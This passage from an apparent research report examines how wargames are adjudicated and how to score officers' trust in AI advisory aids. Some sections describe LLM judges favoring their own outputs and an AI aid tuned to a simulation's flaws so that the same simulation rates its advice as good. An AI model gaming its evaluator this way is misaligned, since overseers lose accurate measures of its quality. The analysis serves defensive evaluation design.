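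Hanley reports that, in World War II, experimental results overstated the rate at which forces inflicted casualties by a factor of two for tanks, three for artillery duels and seven for infantry actions. If the same factor applied to both sides, the winner under Lanchester's law would not change. But if Blue's figure came from infantry trials and Red's from tank trials, Blue's relative effectiveness would be 3.5 times too high. Correcting the error would reduce it from 1.5 to 0.43, and Red would win with about 100 of its 120 units left.

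Hanley reports that before the 1991 Gulf War, models predicted 30,000 US casualties. There were about 300, half of them outside battle. This is one war, and Hanley does not identify the models. Still, Davis and Blumenthal described a weakness in the models of the time: in November 1990, most analysts' models focused almost entirely on US and allied defense, even though the United States was considering a ground attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait.

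Testing a model on past battles is the obvious remedy, but the known result can easily influence the test. Lawrence (1997), in *Validating A Combat Model (Part IV)*, described a test of the TNDM, a model developed by the military historian Trevor Dupuy, on battalion-level battles from World War I, World War II and later wars. The testers first ran each battle from the historical record, assuming that both sides fought equally well. They used the result to work out how much better one side must have fought, then ran the battle again with that value. Only the first run tests whether the model can predict the winner, because the second uses the real battle to set one of its inputs.

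A trainer scoring a fight that has never happened cannot make that adjustment. Davis and Blumenthal observed that historical outcomes were unrelated to the raw ratio of forces. The outcomes made sense once models allowed for terrain, preparation and training, but analysts may not know some of those values before a battle. They concluded that models are sometimes more useful for explaining battles afterward than for predicting them.

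Small errors in many inputs can also add up. Hanley gives a rule of thumb from World War II analysts, which multiplies the typical percentage error in the inputs by the square root of their number. With a typical error of 10%, the result could be off by a factor of about 7 for 5,000 inputs, or about 32 for a campaign model with 100,000. The rule is crude because many inputs barely affect any one battle, and a single input was enough to change the winner in the worked example.

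The same analysts were reluctant to recommend a change unless they could show that it improved results about threefold. A trainer could borrow this standard. If the model gives losses of 12 vehicles at the northern river crossing and 30 at the southern one, the factor of 2.5 between them is too small to mark an override wrong. Losses of 5 and 30 would be enough. This standard would probably reduce errors in the answer key, but it would also drop the close decisions that officers most need to practice.

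### Overrides during an exercise

A "computer-adjudicated" result may be partly a human decision, because controllers sometimes override the software. *Improving Virtual / Constructive Training and Experimentation with Human Adjudication* (Yanoschik, 2011) describes the procedures for a March 2011 US Army experiment with 496 participants and five linked simulations. Staff could request a "magic kill", a "magic move", new supplies or the return of destroyed units.

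Many overrides correct obvious errors, such as a pistol bullet destroying a tank or an intact bridge stopping traffic. In one case, a helicopter crashed because its operator had left the controls during a real tornado warning, and the staff asked for it to be restored. Restoring it would make the answer key more accurate, since the crash was unrelated to anyone's tactics.

Other overrides help the exercise run but make its outcome less reliable as an answer key. Controllers may move an enemy unit faster than it could travel so that a scripted event can happen. An experiment's director may also revive enemy units that the friendly side destroyed fairly, so that it still has an opponent. Reviving them, like the return of sunk ships in Millennium Challenge, erases evidence that the decision to attack had worked.

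Players can also be wrong about what counts as an error. In another experiment, a player asked for 15 soldiers back because an enemy soldier had "appeared out of nowhere" and started shooting. The enemy team explained that the soldier had spent about four hours moving into the position undetected. Granting the request would have hidden the player's failure to guard the position.

Revived units can distort the statistics too. In Yanoschik's example, the enemy destroys 10 tanks, controllers revive four, and the enemy destroys those four again. The software may then report 14 losses. A trainer needs the override log to correct the figure, but many of the request forms in the 2011 experiment were incomplete or made no sense to the reader. Yanoschik published sample entries from the log but no total, so we don't know how much of the final result came from human overrides.

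If controllers log the reason for each override, a trainer can tell which result belongs in the answer key. It is the corrected result if the controllers fixed a software error, or the original if they only wanted to keep the exercise going.

### STORM and WarMatrix

The Synthetic Theater Operations Research Model (STORM) simulates air, space, ground and naval campaigns, including supply and weather. Burns and colleagues summarize a 2022 presentation at the Naval War College on a version that can adjudicate wargames. The presenter, Charles Starkey, worked for an outside organization, Group W, and his presentation is not evidence that the College uses STORM in its own games. However, campaign analyses are among the sources of the tables in the College's Halsey Alfa game.

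In Starkey's version, players give orders on a map, STORM typically simulates the next 12 hours, and the players respond to the results. STORM could calculate 30 days of ground combat within seconds. It does this by deriving coefficients from the losses and ammunition use in a more detailed model of a 48-hour engagement, then applying them to the forces in the game. STORM's ground results therefore depend on another model, and agreement between the two shows only that the calibration worked, not that either matches real combat.

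Group W also ran a 30-game tournament between an expert wargamer and a person with AI recommendations. In the first round, the expert lost 94 aircraft and the AI-assisted player lost one. The AI may have given excellent advice, or it may have exploited a weakness in STORM that a real enemy would not share. The second possibility is a particular concern if the AI's developers trained it on STORM.

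The US Air Force's WarMatrix is a newer system that combines simulations with AI tools for planning and analysis. In Heckmann (2026), *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming*, Thomas Lawhead, a senior Air Force official, complained that a game could take up to a year to prepare and weeks to play, yet produce only a "'Monte Carlo' of one". A Monte Carlo analysis repeats a calculation many times with different random draws, so Lawhead meant that each game gave the Air Force only one result. He wanted software, rather than people, to adjudicate the moves.

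The Air Force first used WarMatrix in a two-week wargame that ended on March 27, 2026, with more than 150 participants. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) called the game an "initial operating concept test". Together with a set of slides, the U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix*, it gives a fair idea of what the service wants and what it has shown so far:

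| Stated aim | What the Air Force has reported |
|---|---|
| Prepare games faster | A 70–80% cut in the time needed to develop wargames and operational plans |
| Adjudicate with simulations | More than six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time |
| Make results traceable | Software that logs events, and a dataset for analysis after the game |
| Produce realistic outcomes | A statement that "physics-based" models kept outcomes realistic, but no accuracy figures |

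The time savings could be valuable for scoring because they would let a trainer test more plans. But they are not evidence that the system picks the right plan. To check that, the Air Force would need to compare WarMatrix's results with field exercises or past battles, and it does not appear to have published such a comparison. Rerunning the software also repeats only the orders that players gave, even though a commander might have ordered something else on the second day if a different seed had sunk a carrier on the first.

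It is unclear how much control human umpires had. The announcement says that human judgment remains central to adjudication, while the slides promise "100% Engagement Adjudication" with outcomes from AFSIM, an Air Force simulation framework. Both could be true if people review the software's results, but a trainer would then need to know how often the reviewers changed those results.

Physics-based models also leave out much of what commanders do. In November 2026, Niewood, the Air Force studies director, suggested that AI "personas" of commanders and operators might help represent the fog of war, as Losey reported. If modelers used such personas, someone would have to check whether they decide as real commanders do.

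In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Naval War College faculty members Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) doubt that more technology makes a wargame more rigorous. They argue that the data about future wars are incomplete and speculative, so detailed software can seem more precise than its inputs justify. They write that players can question a human umpire's reasons but often accept a computer's result without asking. Players may also try to beat the software instead of learning to fight the enemy. An officer whose score depends on the software would have even more reason to try to beat it.

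Compton and Mroszczyk contrast people and software a little too neatly. Umpires don't always explain their decisions, and a well-documented model may be easier to check than a hurried panel. The two had also helped write the earlier account of Global 21 that credited modeling with more accurate combat outcomes. These positions are compatible if the benefit depends on what the model calculates. The 2025 article does recommend several uses for models, such as running common engagements in advance to get a range of likely results, or working out which sensors can detect which forces.

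That last use suggests that a trainer could most safely score computer results that come from physical calculations. Suppose the AI aid advises a captain to turn off the ship's radar because an enemy aircraft would detect it. Whether the aircraft would detect the radar depends mostly on distance, power and the curve of the Earth, and engineers can test the calculation at sea. The software's prediction of whether the enemy commander would then risk an attack is less safe to score, because it depends on what its programmers assumed about how a person would decide.

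## Scenario assumptions and the difference between a game and a war

A wargame's result depends on the situation that the scenario's designer set up, even if the umpire is consistent and the combat model gets its physics right. If the enemy has two days' warning of the river crossing, its guns will be in range of the northern site when the brigade arrives, and the AI aid's advice to cross there could be bad. If the enemy has only six hours' warning, its guns will still be on the road, and the same advice could be good.

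Warning time is one of the assumptions that can determine a game's outcome before play begins. The designer also decides which allies open their bases, what the enemy wants, how many missiles each side has and what political leaders allow commanders to attack. Hanley calls wargames and campaign simulations "pseudoexperiments" because they are experiments on a model instead of on reality.

### How far assumptions moved the Taiwan games

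Organizers play most wargames only once, so nobody learns what would have happened under other assumptions. A useful exception comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organization in Washington. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023), in *The First Battle of the Next War*, described 24 games there about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. They kept the same combat rules throughout. They first set every assumption to the value they thought most likely, then tried less likely values:

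| Assumption | Most likely value | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | US forces mobilize 14 days before the invasion | They mobilize on the day | China gets far more troops ashore |
| Allied access | US aircraft fight from bases in Japan | Japan stays neutral | Most US fighters cannot take an effective part |
| Munitions | The JASSM-ER, a plentiful missile built for land targets, can also hit ships | It cannot hit ships at sea | The invasion fleet survives longer |
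| Rules of engagement | US forces may strike mainland China | They may not | If the JASSM-ER also cannot hit ships, it has few useful targets |

They did not vary the enemy's aim, since China invaded in every game. A later CSIS series, *Lights Out?*, comprised 26 games about a blockade of Taiwan. Mark Cancian said in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that many of its scenarios led to huge convoy battles. An AI aid's recommendation to buy more escort ships might therefore be poor advice for an invasion but good advice for a blockade.

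The invasion games ended very differently depending on the assumptions:

| Scenario | Results | Average area China held at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely assumptions | Two Chinese defeats, one stalemate leaning against China | 2,600 km² |
| Favorable to China | Three clear Chinese defeats, the rest stalemates | 6,240 km² |
| Favorable to Taiwan | Two Chinese defeats | 780 km² or less |
| Taiwan fights alone | Chinese victory | All 36,000 km² |
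| Japan neutral and US bombers ineffective | Chinese victory | Not reported |

The report gives two counts of the games favorable to China, 19 and 18. None of these games ended in a clear Chinese success.

Some of the variation came from the players. In the three games with the most likely assumptions, the United States lost between 168 and 372 aircraft, partly because one Chinese team left the bases in Japan alone. When the only change was that the JASSM-ER could not hit ships, three games produced one Chinese defeat and two stalemates leaning against China, compared with two defeats and one stalemate under the most likely assumptions. With so few games, different players could easily account for that shift. The evidence that keeping the United States out of the war changes the outcome is much stronger.

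The report lists 25 alternative assumptions, which can be switched on or off in about 33.5 million (2²⁵) combinations, too many to test. Most games therefore changed several assumptions at once, and the team ranked their importance by judgment. The team also judged who was winning after about three weeks of simulated combat, although the full campaign would generally have taken months.

It can be hard to guess which side an assumption will help. In their most likely case, Cancian and colleagues assumed that only 5.6% to 7.4% of anti-ship missiles would get through ships' defenses. In real attacks since 1967 on ships that were alert and defending themselves, 34 of 124 missiles (27%) hit. When Cancian and colleagues raised the hit rate to 25% for both sides, Taiwan's prospects improved because China had far more ships exposed.

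### Right in the scenario and right in war

If the AI aid advises the American commander to fire JASSM-ERs at the invasion fleet, the commander should accept under the most likely assumptions. In games that assume the missile cannot hit a moving ship, accepting wastes the stock, and American teams used it against ports and air bases instead. Cancian and colleagues could not establish from public documents what the real missile will be able to do. An answer key that is correct for the game can therefore be wrong for a real war.

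Whether this matters depends on what the trainer wants to teach. If the aim is to see whether officers check advice against the evidence, the key only has to be right in the scenario, provided they could have known the relevant assumption. An officer who has been briefed that the missile cannot track moving ships makes a mistake by accepting the advice, even if the real missile can. This fits Carafano's standard of judging commanders by what they knew. But if the briefing doesn't mention the missile's abilities, the trainer is scoring the officer's guess about what the designer assumed.

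An answer key that is correct only within a wargame's scenario is not enough to teach officers how far to trust a particular AI aid in war. Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time in exercises but 60% of the time in combat, and an officer should accept its advice only when more than 80% sure it is right. The officer will learn from correctly scored exercises to accept the advice without much checking. In combat, an officer with that habit would act on bad advice four times in ten.

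The choice of scenarios also affects this lesson. In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), a collection of papers by a Military Operations Research Society working group, group member Roger Meade wrote that a game's assumptions need only be possible, not realistic or even plausible. That standard is reasonable for testing whether officers notice bad advice, but a course made up of unlikely scenarios would give them a false idea of how often the aid is wrong.

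Designers often choose hard scenarios on purpose. Cancian and colleagues note that some games are stress tests meant to find weaknesses in a plan. Others cover only the first few days of a war with China, when US forces are weakest because few reinforcements have arrived. An officer who trained only on such games would see advice to attack fail more often than it probably would over a whole campaign.

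Political assumptions are easy to overlook. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, described a game at the US Naval War College in 2000 in which a small group of experts played the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, they made quick, aggressive decisions, which let the American commanders strike first and win decisively. The organizers attributed the win to fast, networked command. Rubel, who was watching, thought the leadership's behavior was too unrealistic to support that conclusion. The same behavior would have made an AI aid that recommended striking first look very good.

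The score for some advice depends less on the scenario assumptions. In the CSIS games, surface ships that approached Taiwan were doomed both under the most likely assumptions and under those that favored China. When Japan was neutral, a massed US fleet that tried to relieve the island was also largely destroyed. In all these scenarios, a trainer could credit an officer for overriding advice to send the fleet there. The credit would still depend on the combat rules, which were the same in every game.

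### Comparing games with later events

The record for weapons is fairly clear because people can count hits in both tests and combat. Cancian and colleagues report that tests before the Vietnam War indicated that two American air-to-air missiles would hit 71% and 65% of the time. In combat, their kill rates were 9% and 15%. A trainer should therefore be cautious even about rulings based on physical tests, since pilots in combat may not fire under test conditions.

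Assumptions about people have gone wrong too. Before the 1991 Gulf War, game results depended heavily on whether eight years of fighting Iran had left Iraq's army hardened or weary. Modelers assumed Iraqi forces were as capable as they looked on paper, which helps explain why they forecast too many US casualties. In 2022, many commentators expected a decisive Russian victory in Ukraine because they believed Russia's modernization program had made its army much more effective.

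Asking people to play the two sides may help with this kind of question. In 2002, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green published an experiment on six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute. Some participants read about a conflict and predicted the parties' decision from a list of options. Others acted out the conflict as the parties, and Green counted their decision as the forecast. Averaged across the six conflicts, 64% of the role-play forecasts were correct, compared with 28% for people who used their own judgment and 37% for game theory experts.

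Peter Perla, a wargame designer in Downes-Martin's working group, cited Green's study as evidence that games can predict people's reactions better than other techniques. The difference in accuracy is large, but the 158 role-play forecasts covered only six conflicts, so they amount to only six tests of whether role-play works in a new one. Most of the role-players were students, and they were predicting decisions, not battle losses. The study therefore gives some support for using role-players to judge whether an enemy commander would counterattack, but hardly any for using them to judge how many vehicles the brigade would lose.

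An answer key that was only 64% accurate would also be a poor one. If a key to yes-or-no questions were wrong at random 36% of the time, a 10-point difference between two trainees' scores would shrink to 2.8 points. Green's questions had more than two possible answers, so role-players might do better on yes-or-no questions.

Staff at Marine Corps University wargamed a Russian invasion of Ukraine shortly before the real one and described their game in early March 2022, when the war was about a week old. They could therefore compare the game with only the opening days of the war. Russia's withdrawal from around Kyiv, which changed the course of the war, came about a month later. A good match in the first week would have done little to help a trainer score advice about the whole campaign.

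Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College repeatedly played out a war with Japan. Rubel writes that the games kept indicating that the fleet would need bases in the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall islands before it could relieve the Philippines. Many officers wanted to sail directly from Hawaii to the Philippines, and their view prevailed until the mid-1930s. In 1944, US forces captured bases in the Marshalls and Marianas as they advanced across the Pacific, much as the games had suggested.

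The games were less useful for predicting weapons and tactics. In a paper for Downes-Martin and colleagues, Hanley says that the games did not predict kamikaze attacks, torpedoes or radar, and could not have predicted atomic bombs. An answer key based on the games might have been reliable for scoring advice about distance and supply, but not for scoring advice that depended on how a new weapon would perform.

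The match over the islands is also weaker evidence than it seems, because officers who had played the games went on to plan and command the real campaign. If they seized island bases partly because of what they had learned in the games, the campaign was not an independent test of the games.

### Why one match proves little

A war happens only once, though it could have gone many ways. Suppose one game gives an invader an 80% chance of success, another gives it 30%, and the invasion fails. Failure was 3.5 times as likely according to the second game (0.7 / 0.2). Someone who had trusted both games equally should be about 78% confident that the second gave the more accurate odds. That is useful evidence, but it leaves more than a one-in-five chance that the first game was more accurate and the invader was unlucky.

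When a game matches a war in several details, the extra matches add less evidence than they appear to, because one cause can produce many of them. If an invader's trucks run out of fuel, its columns stall, its guns stop firing and its infantry may surrender. A game that predicted the fuel shortage would probably get the rest right too, so these matches should count as little more than one match.

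People also tend to remember the successes. Hanley credits games with predicting the outcome of the Russo-Japanese War and anticipating the 1968 Tet Offensive. He also describes a February 1990 game about an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, and Iraq invaded six months later. But if 20 games each had an even chance of naming the winner of a war, about 10 would be right by luck, and an enthusiast could cite only those 10. To judge the method, we would need a list of all the games, including the failures.

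In the Kuwait case, the scenario started with the invasion, so the game did not predict it. More impressively, the game exposed shortages of transport and precision weapons that US forces then faced in reality. A trainer could have used the game to score advice about moving forces to the Gulf, but not advice about whether Iraq would invade.

### What kind of knowledge a game provides

In a 2006 article, Rubel treats this as a question about what knowledge a game can validly produce. He calls this knowledge "indicative", meaning it can point to possibilities and likely causes and effects, but people must use judgment in applying it to a real war. He also accepts that a right decision can still fail, which is another reason to score the major on expected losses.

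Rubel trusts results more when fixed rules produce them. If those rules represent combat well, an analyst can work backward from a result to the decisions that caused it. In freely judged games, umpires sometimes start with the situation the organizers need next and work out what must have led to it. Such games can reveal defects in a plan, but Rubel says they cannot show who would win. A trainer who accepts this could score whether the major spotted a defect in the AI aid's advice, but should not base the score on the umpire's verdict on the battle.

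Counting results across games can also mislead. In Rubel's example, two games end with several ships of the same type sunk. The first game tests the ships' defenses, but in the second, the umpires sink the ships to see how commanders handle reports of the losses. Anyone who combined the two results would overestimate the ships' weakness. An answer key that pools games from different exercises could contain the same mistake.

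Downes-Martin's working group defined a valid wargame as one with suitable objectives, play that follows the design, honest and complete reporting, and acceptance by the sponsor. The group called this definition necessary but insufficient. A game could meet all four conditions and still be wrong about war, so a trainer can't rely on them alone to justify an answer key. Hanley proposed also checking simulations by having separate teams model the same problem. If two teams write the river-crossing scenario independently and disagree about the better site, the trainer should not score that choice. Agreement would be encouraging, though both teams could have made the same bad assumption.

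Others value games mainly for insight and practice. Rubel (2019), in *The Medium Is the Message*, wrote that games "reveal rather than prove" and cannot be regarded as predictive, but that they prepare people to decide under uncertainty. He credited the interwar games with giving officers a place to try new ideas and disagree without fear of embarrassment or punishment. Scoring could undermine this. If losing a game might keep the major from being promoted, accepting the AI aid's advice could become the safe choice, because the major could blame the aid for a bad result.

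This is a strong argument for keeping some games unscored. But unchecked practice could let an officer repeat the same mistake for years. The working group's members also did not think all training had to be open-ended. Hanley wrote that using games strictly for training requires assuming that someone already knows the questions and the correct answers.

Both positions still allow researchers to study how players make decisions. Rubel pointed out in 2006 that when players use real communications and procedures to command imaginary forces, the command process itself is real, so researchers can treat observations of it as experimental data. Reliance can be studied in the same way, because the major really does read the advice, check it or fail to check it, and accept or override it, even though the river and the enemy are imaginary. A trainer could give similar officers the same recommendation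 but vary the briefing, so that enemy guns are within range of the northern site in one version and far away in the other. If both groups accept the recommendation equally often, the officers are probably not using the information about the guns.

Officers may still behave differently in war. Rubel found that players tend to be more aggressive than real commanders because no lives are at stake, and recalled Cold War games in which players lost amphibious groups by leaving them exposed. Officers who accept risky advice in a game might refuse it in combat, so the trainer should be cautious about using their acceptance rate to predict their wartime decisions.

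## When the AI aid and the umpire share the same assumptions

If two teams designing the same scenario can make the same bad assumption, so can an AI aid and the umpire who rules on its advice. Suppose both assume that the enemy needs six hours to move its guns to the northern site, but a real enemy would need two. The aid recommends the north because it expects the brigade to cross before the guns arrive, and the umpire rules the crossing a success for the same reason. A major who doubted the six-hour figure and went south is then marked down for overriding good advice.

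### Why shared errors reward accepting everything

Suppose the aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are good. The umpire endorses all 80, but also 12 of the 20 bad ones. One trainee accepts everything. Another has perfect judgment and overrides exactly the 20 bad recommendations. Their scores depend on the answer key:

| Answer key | Accepts everything | Overrides exactly the 20 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
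| No errors | 80 | 100 |
| Wrong at random in 10% of cases | 74 | 90 |
| Endorses 12 of the aid's 20 mistakes | 92 | 88 |

With shared errors, the trainee who accepts everything gets 80 + 12 = 92 marks, while the one with perfect judgment gets 80 for the good recommendations and 8 for the bad ones, or 88 in total. If the key were instead wrong at random in 12% of cases, they would get about 73 and 88. Random errors also lower the better trainee's score, but they keep the two in the right order, so the number of errors doesn't explain the reversed ranking.

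The trainees differ only on the bad recommendations, so the one who accepts everything scores higher whenever the umpire endorses more than half of these, however accurate the aid is. If the umpire endorses fewer than half, the trainees are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them shrinks. For example, if the umpire endorsed six of the 20, the trainee who accepts everything would score 86 and the other 94, a gap of eight points instead of 20.

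Repeating the game doesn't help, because an umpire who shares the aid's assumptions will endorse the same 12 mistakes every time.

The feedback will probably also teach the trainee with perfect judgment to override less, because the key marks 12 of 20 correct overrides as wrong. The eight overrides that earn credit are for mistakes the umpire could already recognize, so the training helps least with the mistakes that only the trainee would have caught.

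A trainer can check for this problem by calculating the score of an imaginary trainee who accepts all of the aid's advice. Random errors in the key would pull that score below the aid's true accuracy, from 80 to 74 in the example, so a score well above 80 suggests that the key favors the aid. But the trainer needs to know the aid's accuracy from tests with a different umpire, and a lenient umpire who lets most plans succeed would also produce a high score.

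### One language model as adviser and umpire

An aid and an umpire share assumptions most directly when the same language model does both jobs. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied a similar arrangement, in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compared summaries of news articles, including their own. The models favored their own summaries over those by people and other models. GPT-4 could pick out its own work 73.5% of the time, and training models to recognize their own writing better increased the preference.

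A model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by comparing how different models ranked the same answer. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, then each ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models placed it. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that models rank their own answers higher than other models do, but not which ranking is correct.

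Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks where a program could check the answer. They counted how often a model wrongly passed work that had failed a test, which is close to measuring how many of the aid's mistakes an umpire endorses. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the largest Qwen model showed no clear bias. A high ratio doesn't mean that a model passed most of its own failures. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong and the alternative was right, so better models may not solve the problem.

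Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most measured self-preference comes from the difficulty of the questions. A model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to judge answers to it. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and found that the judge often favored the replacement nearly as much. By their estimate, difficulty explains about 90% of the self-preference in earlier experiments. Pombal and colleagues also allowed for difficulty and still found a strong bias in GPT-5 on most of its failures, so the size of the true effect is unsettled.

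The dispute matters less to a trainer than it seems, because the major loses the mark whether the umpire is biased toward its own output or just can't solve the problem. If the aid gets the river crossing wrong because the problem is too hard for it, the same model acting as umpire will probably miss the mistake too.

An umpire may favor the AI aid's advice even when the two are different models, if those models are related. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models, where a family is a line of models from one developer. No model judged its own output, but judges still gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave them. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and allowing for this reduced the effect by 61%. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges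 also favor models trained on the judge's output, so an aid and an umpire with different brand names may still be closely related.

None of these studies had models judge military plans, so they give a trainer a reason to test for the bias but no estimate of its size in a wargame.

### Tuning the aid on the simulation that scores it

An aid can also learn a simulation's faults. In November 2025 the US Air Force asked companies for wargaming simulations that run up to 10,000 times faster than real time, which would fit a 30-day campaign into just over four minutes (DefenseScoop, 2025). It also wanted AI agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and repeats those that score well. These agents would play adversaries, but a developer could train an adviser the same way. If the simulation wrongly lets tanks cross a marsh at full speed, the adviser will learn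 to recommend crossing the marsh, and the same simulation will score that advice as good.

Tuning an aid against the umpire's simulation can make the two share even the simulation's random errors. Suppose an aid tries 100 crossing plans in a simulation and recommends the one with the lowest losses. Each plan would really lose 20 vehicles, but the simulation's estimate for each is off by a fixed amount, and these errors have a standard deviation of four vehicles across the plans. The lowest of 100 such estimates is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so the recommended plan will appear to lose only about 10 vehicles. If the trainer scores the advice with the same simulation, the result will be about 10 again. A second simulation with unrelated errors would show about 20.

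### The Command and General Staff College wargame

Some of the conditions for shared error already exist at the US Army Command and General Staff College. On November 12, 2025, 32 officers there used an AI agent to test their plans for a campaign in the Indo-Pacific. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) reports that they got through nine turns, compared with about two a day in a game with dice.

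In Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, the instructors and students who ran the game report that they gave the agent the scenario, joint doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and tables of missile hit probabilities. After each turn, the agent reported losses and new positions, and recommended what information the commander should seek next. The same system therefore ruled on moves and gave some advice. According to the article, the officers made the plans. Neither account reports a test of whether the agent favored plans written by AI.

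The officers corrected the agent when its loss estimates looked too optimistic, and made enemy missiles deadlier when it underestimated a salvo. They also checked its results against the missile tables. This check can catch an agent misreading a table, but not an error in the table itself. An AI aid with the same tables would share the error, even if it used an unrelated model, and a human umpire who had studied the same handbook might share it too.

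The article also says that hundreds of "monte carlo" iterations inside each turn made nine turns equivalent to 900. But the iterations all use the same tables and the same model, so they are not 900 independent tests of a plan.

Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes another experiment at the college, in which the staff told an AI agent to act as an impartial adjudicator. When they described every friendly action in detail, its rulings consistently favored friendly forces. The staff found the results more realistic when they used a shorter prompt.

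In one turn, three friendly companies attacked more than five enemy companies. The agent ruled that the friendly force kept 75% of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40%. The officers thought this too optimistic. The agent attributed the result to air and artillery support, citing doctrinal tables. When the officers reran the turn with weak air and artillery support, friendly combat power fell to 55%, and they concluded that the agent's logic was sound. The rerun exposed their unstated assumption that the support would have little effect, but it showed only that the agent's rulings responded sensibly to its inputs. If the tables overrate air support, comparing the two runs would not reveal the error, because both relied on the same tables.

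Other uses of AI in military education could bring advice and adjudication closer together. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a language model playing the headquarters above the students in another of the college's exercises. War Room (2026) reports that Army War College faculty used AI to help write responses to students' moves in a freely judged game. The U.S. Naval War College announced in June 2026 that two students had built an AI tool to assess how likely courses of action are to succeed. The college intends the tool for wargames and for planners and operators, so an officer could end up planning with the same tool that the umpire uses to rule on the plan.

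### The same tools for both sides

Shared assumptions can distort a game even if the umpire is perfect. Losey reported that on November 30, 2026, Niewood, the Air Force studies director, said the tools the service uses to explore courses of action for its own side "apply equally well on the 'red' side". Niewood said the service definitely plans to use them for both. Niewood was describing the two sides' play, not adjudication.

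Suppose such a tool assumes that the enemy never counterattacks at night. It advises the major to cross at night and then, playing the enemy, keeps the reserve in camp. The umpire correctly rules that nobody attacked the bridge. The answer key records the advice as good, but the game has tested it only against an enemy who behaves as the tool expects. Niewood warns that adversaries may think differently, which is a good reason to have a person, or at least a tool with different assumptions, play the enemy in any game used to score reliance.

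### Using a different model as umpire

Choosing an umpire from another model family should reduce self-preference, but models from different families still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was larger among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model used as the answer key will mark these shared mistakes as correct.

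*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a similar result for three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, when picking the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent. With an 8% error rate, an independent judge would share about 8% of another model's mistakes. At 7.7 times that rate, it would share about 60%, the same proportion as 12 out of 20. Ruling on a wargame is a different task, but the result suggests that the worked example is plausible.

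In the same study, smaller open models shared few mistakes with the leading ones but were wrong about a third of the time. An umpire with that error rate would endorse about a third of the aid's mistakes by chance and reject about a third of its good advice. The trainer would replace shared errors with a larger number of mostly random ones.

Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different model families by majority vote, which reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Even a different kind of automated judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two decision models, an alternative to language models for grading, made errors in many of the same places. Some of this overlap may come from cases where human raters disagreed rather than from mistakes by the judges.

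### Checking with fixed rules

A program that compares a tank's weight with a bridge's limit will not favor the aid's writing style, and it can reject an impossible plan even if the aid and the umpire both approve it. The program has to do the check itself rather than leave it to a language model, because Pombal and colleagues found that language models showed self-preference even when given completely objective criteria. In Epstein's study, starting an AI umpire from a rulebook made its rulings more consistent, though they could still be wrong.

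Rules cover only what someone has written down, and they may come from the same doctrine and threat data as the aid's advice. If the enemy handbook lists six hours as the time needed to move guns, a program that uses this number will approve the northern crossing every time. A trainer should trace the rules' most important numbers to their sources and, where possible, check them against field trials or another agency's estimates.

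### Blind adjudication

The trainer can also hide from the umpire which plan came from the AI. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows why this might help. Ten models rated sets of story elements on a seven-point scale. The same set scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on each criterion when it was labeled as the judge's own choice than when it was labeled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. When the sets had no labels, the researchers found no self-preference after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge.

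Ansari and colleagues got a less encouraging result. Hiding the names did not reduce their judges' bias, which was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 places with them. The results may differ because Chae and colleagues' judges rated selections from a fixed list of sentences, while Ansari and colleagues' judges read full answers in each model's own style. A plan for a river crossing is more like a full answer, so removing the AI's name is probably not enough to prevent the bias.

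It would be better to have a clerk put the AI's plan and its rival into the same template, with similar wording and length. Length matters because Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.3 places higher. The umpire should also judge the plans in both orders. When Awuni and colleagues reversed the order of two answers, their judges picked a different winner 55% of the time. If a ruling changes with the order, the trainer should leave it out of the answer key.

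Human umpires can also judge plans without knowing who proposed them, if they haven't watched the staff use the aid. Blinding them takes extra work, and a clerk who simplifies a plan may remove the detail that made it good. Blinding also doesn't change what the umpire believes about the enemy. An umpire who thinks the guns need six hours to move will approve the northern crossing no matter who proposed it.

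## Scenarios with the answer fixed in advance

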